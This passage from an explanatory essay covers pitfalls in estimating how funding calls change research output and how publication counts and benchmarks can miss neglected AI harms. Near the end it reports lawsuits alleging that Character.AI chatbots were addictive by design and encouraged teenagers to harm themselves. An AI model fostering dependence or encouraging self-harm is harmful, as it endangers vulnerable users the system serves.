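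Suppose that a measles outbreak began a month after the call and would have added 0.9 points to the vaccine share even without the agency's money. The outbreak had no effect on diet research, so the calculation wrongly includes all 0.9 points in the call's effect. The true effect is 0.2 points, or 20 papers instead of 110. A news event can also make the call's effect look smaller than it was. Suppose instead that there was no outbreak, but a dangerous slimming product added 0.3 points to the diet share. Ordinary growth was then only 0.1 points, and the call's true effect was 1.4 points.

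Even without any news, the estimate depends on whether we assume that vaccine and diet papers would have grown by the same number of percentage points or by the same percentage. Diet papers rose by 40%. If vaccine papers would also have risen by 40%, they would have reached 2.8%, and the call added 0.7 points instead of 1.1. Researchers who switch subjects can also inflate the estimate. If the call draws 20 papers a year away from diets and into vaccines, the method adds the loss for diets to the gain for vaccines and gives an effect of 40 papers a year.

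Analysts can check for some of these faults by testing whether the two subjects grew at the same rate in the years before the funding call, or by repeating the calculation with a false date, which should give an effect near zero. Using several comparison harms makes it less likely that one scandal will distort the result. For the outbreak, the best check would be to compare with a country that had measles at the same time but no call.

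Real cases rarely offer such a clean comparison. NSF's rapid pandemic grants, for example, arrived with the pandemic itself, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The agency's 2025 grant cancellations offer a more promising comparison because funding fell without a matching fall in misinformation. But the cancellations also gave researchers a reason to avoid the word "misinformation", so an analyst would have to read what the papers were about instead of searching for the term.

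### Looking for neglected harms

Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, propose that governments use the same kinds of data to decide what to fund, combining publication counts with scores on widely used benchmarks. More money might achieve a lot in a field with few papers and quickly rising scores, while a field with many papers whose scores barely move may be stuck on a problem that needs targeted funding. A government could also notice a burst of research on cyberattacks and pay for more work on defence.

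This would be better than asking whichever experts happen to be available, and it would let outsiders check a funder's claim that a topic is neglected. But the data can mislead. Delaney and colleagues left relevant papers out of the first version of their review because of an error in their code. They corrected it, but a funder who acted on the first version might have paid to fill a gap that didn't exist. Someone who relied only on Silva's count of 11 papers on dangerous capabilities might conclude that hardly anyone was testing for them, although Open Philanthropy was paying for such tests and government institutes were publishing their results outside the conferences.

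A harm also needs a name before anyone can count papers about it. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, adjusted their searches of a publication database until about 90% of the results were relevant. They left out verifiability (whether people can check that a system does what it should) because no search gave clean enough results. Their charts therefore have no line for verifiability, and a reader could easily conclude that nobody studied it. More advanced methods have a similar limit. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses early signs in the literature to forecast which AI topics will start growing rapidly between 2026 and 2028, which can work only for topics that researchers have begun to write about.

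Benchmarks further narrow the range of harms that get attention, because a harm has a score only after someone has paid to build a test for it. A government that funds work on the harms with the worst scores will therefore tend to favour harms that earlier funders had already chosen.

Whittlestone and Clark anticipate part of this problem. They say governments may need to create measures where none exist, and suggest keeping a record of real cases in which AI systems have hurt people. Lawsuits are another source for such a record. By early 2025, Character.AI faced suits alleging that its chatbots were addictive by design and had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. Strauss and colleagues found no paper on addiction or on relationships with chatbots among the 9,439 they collected.
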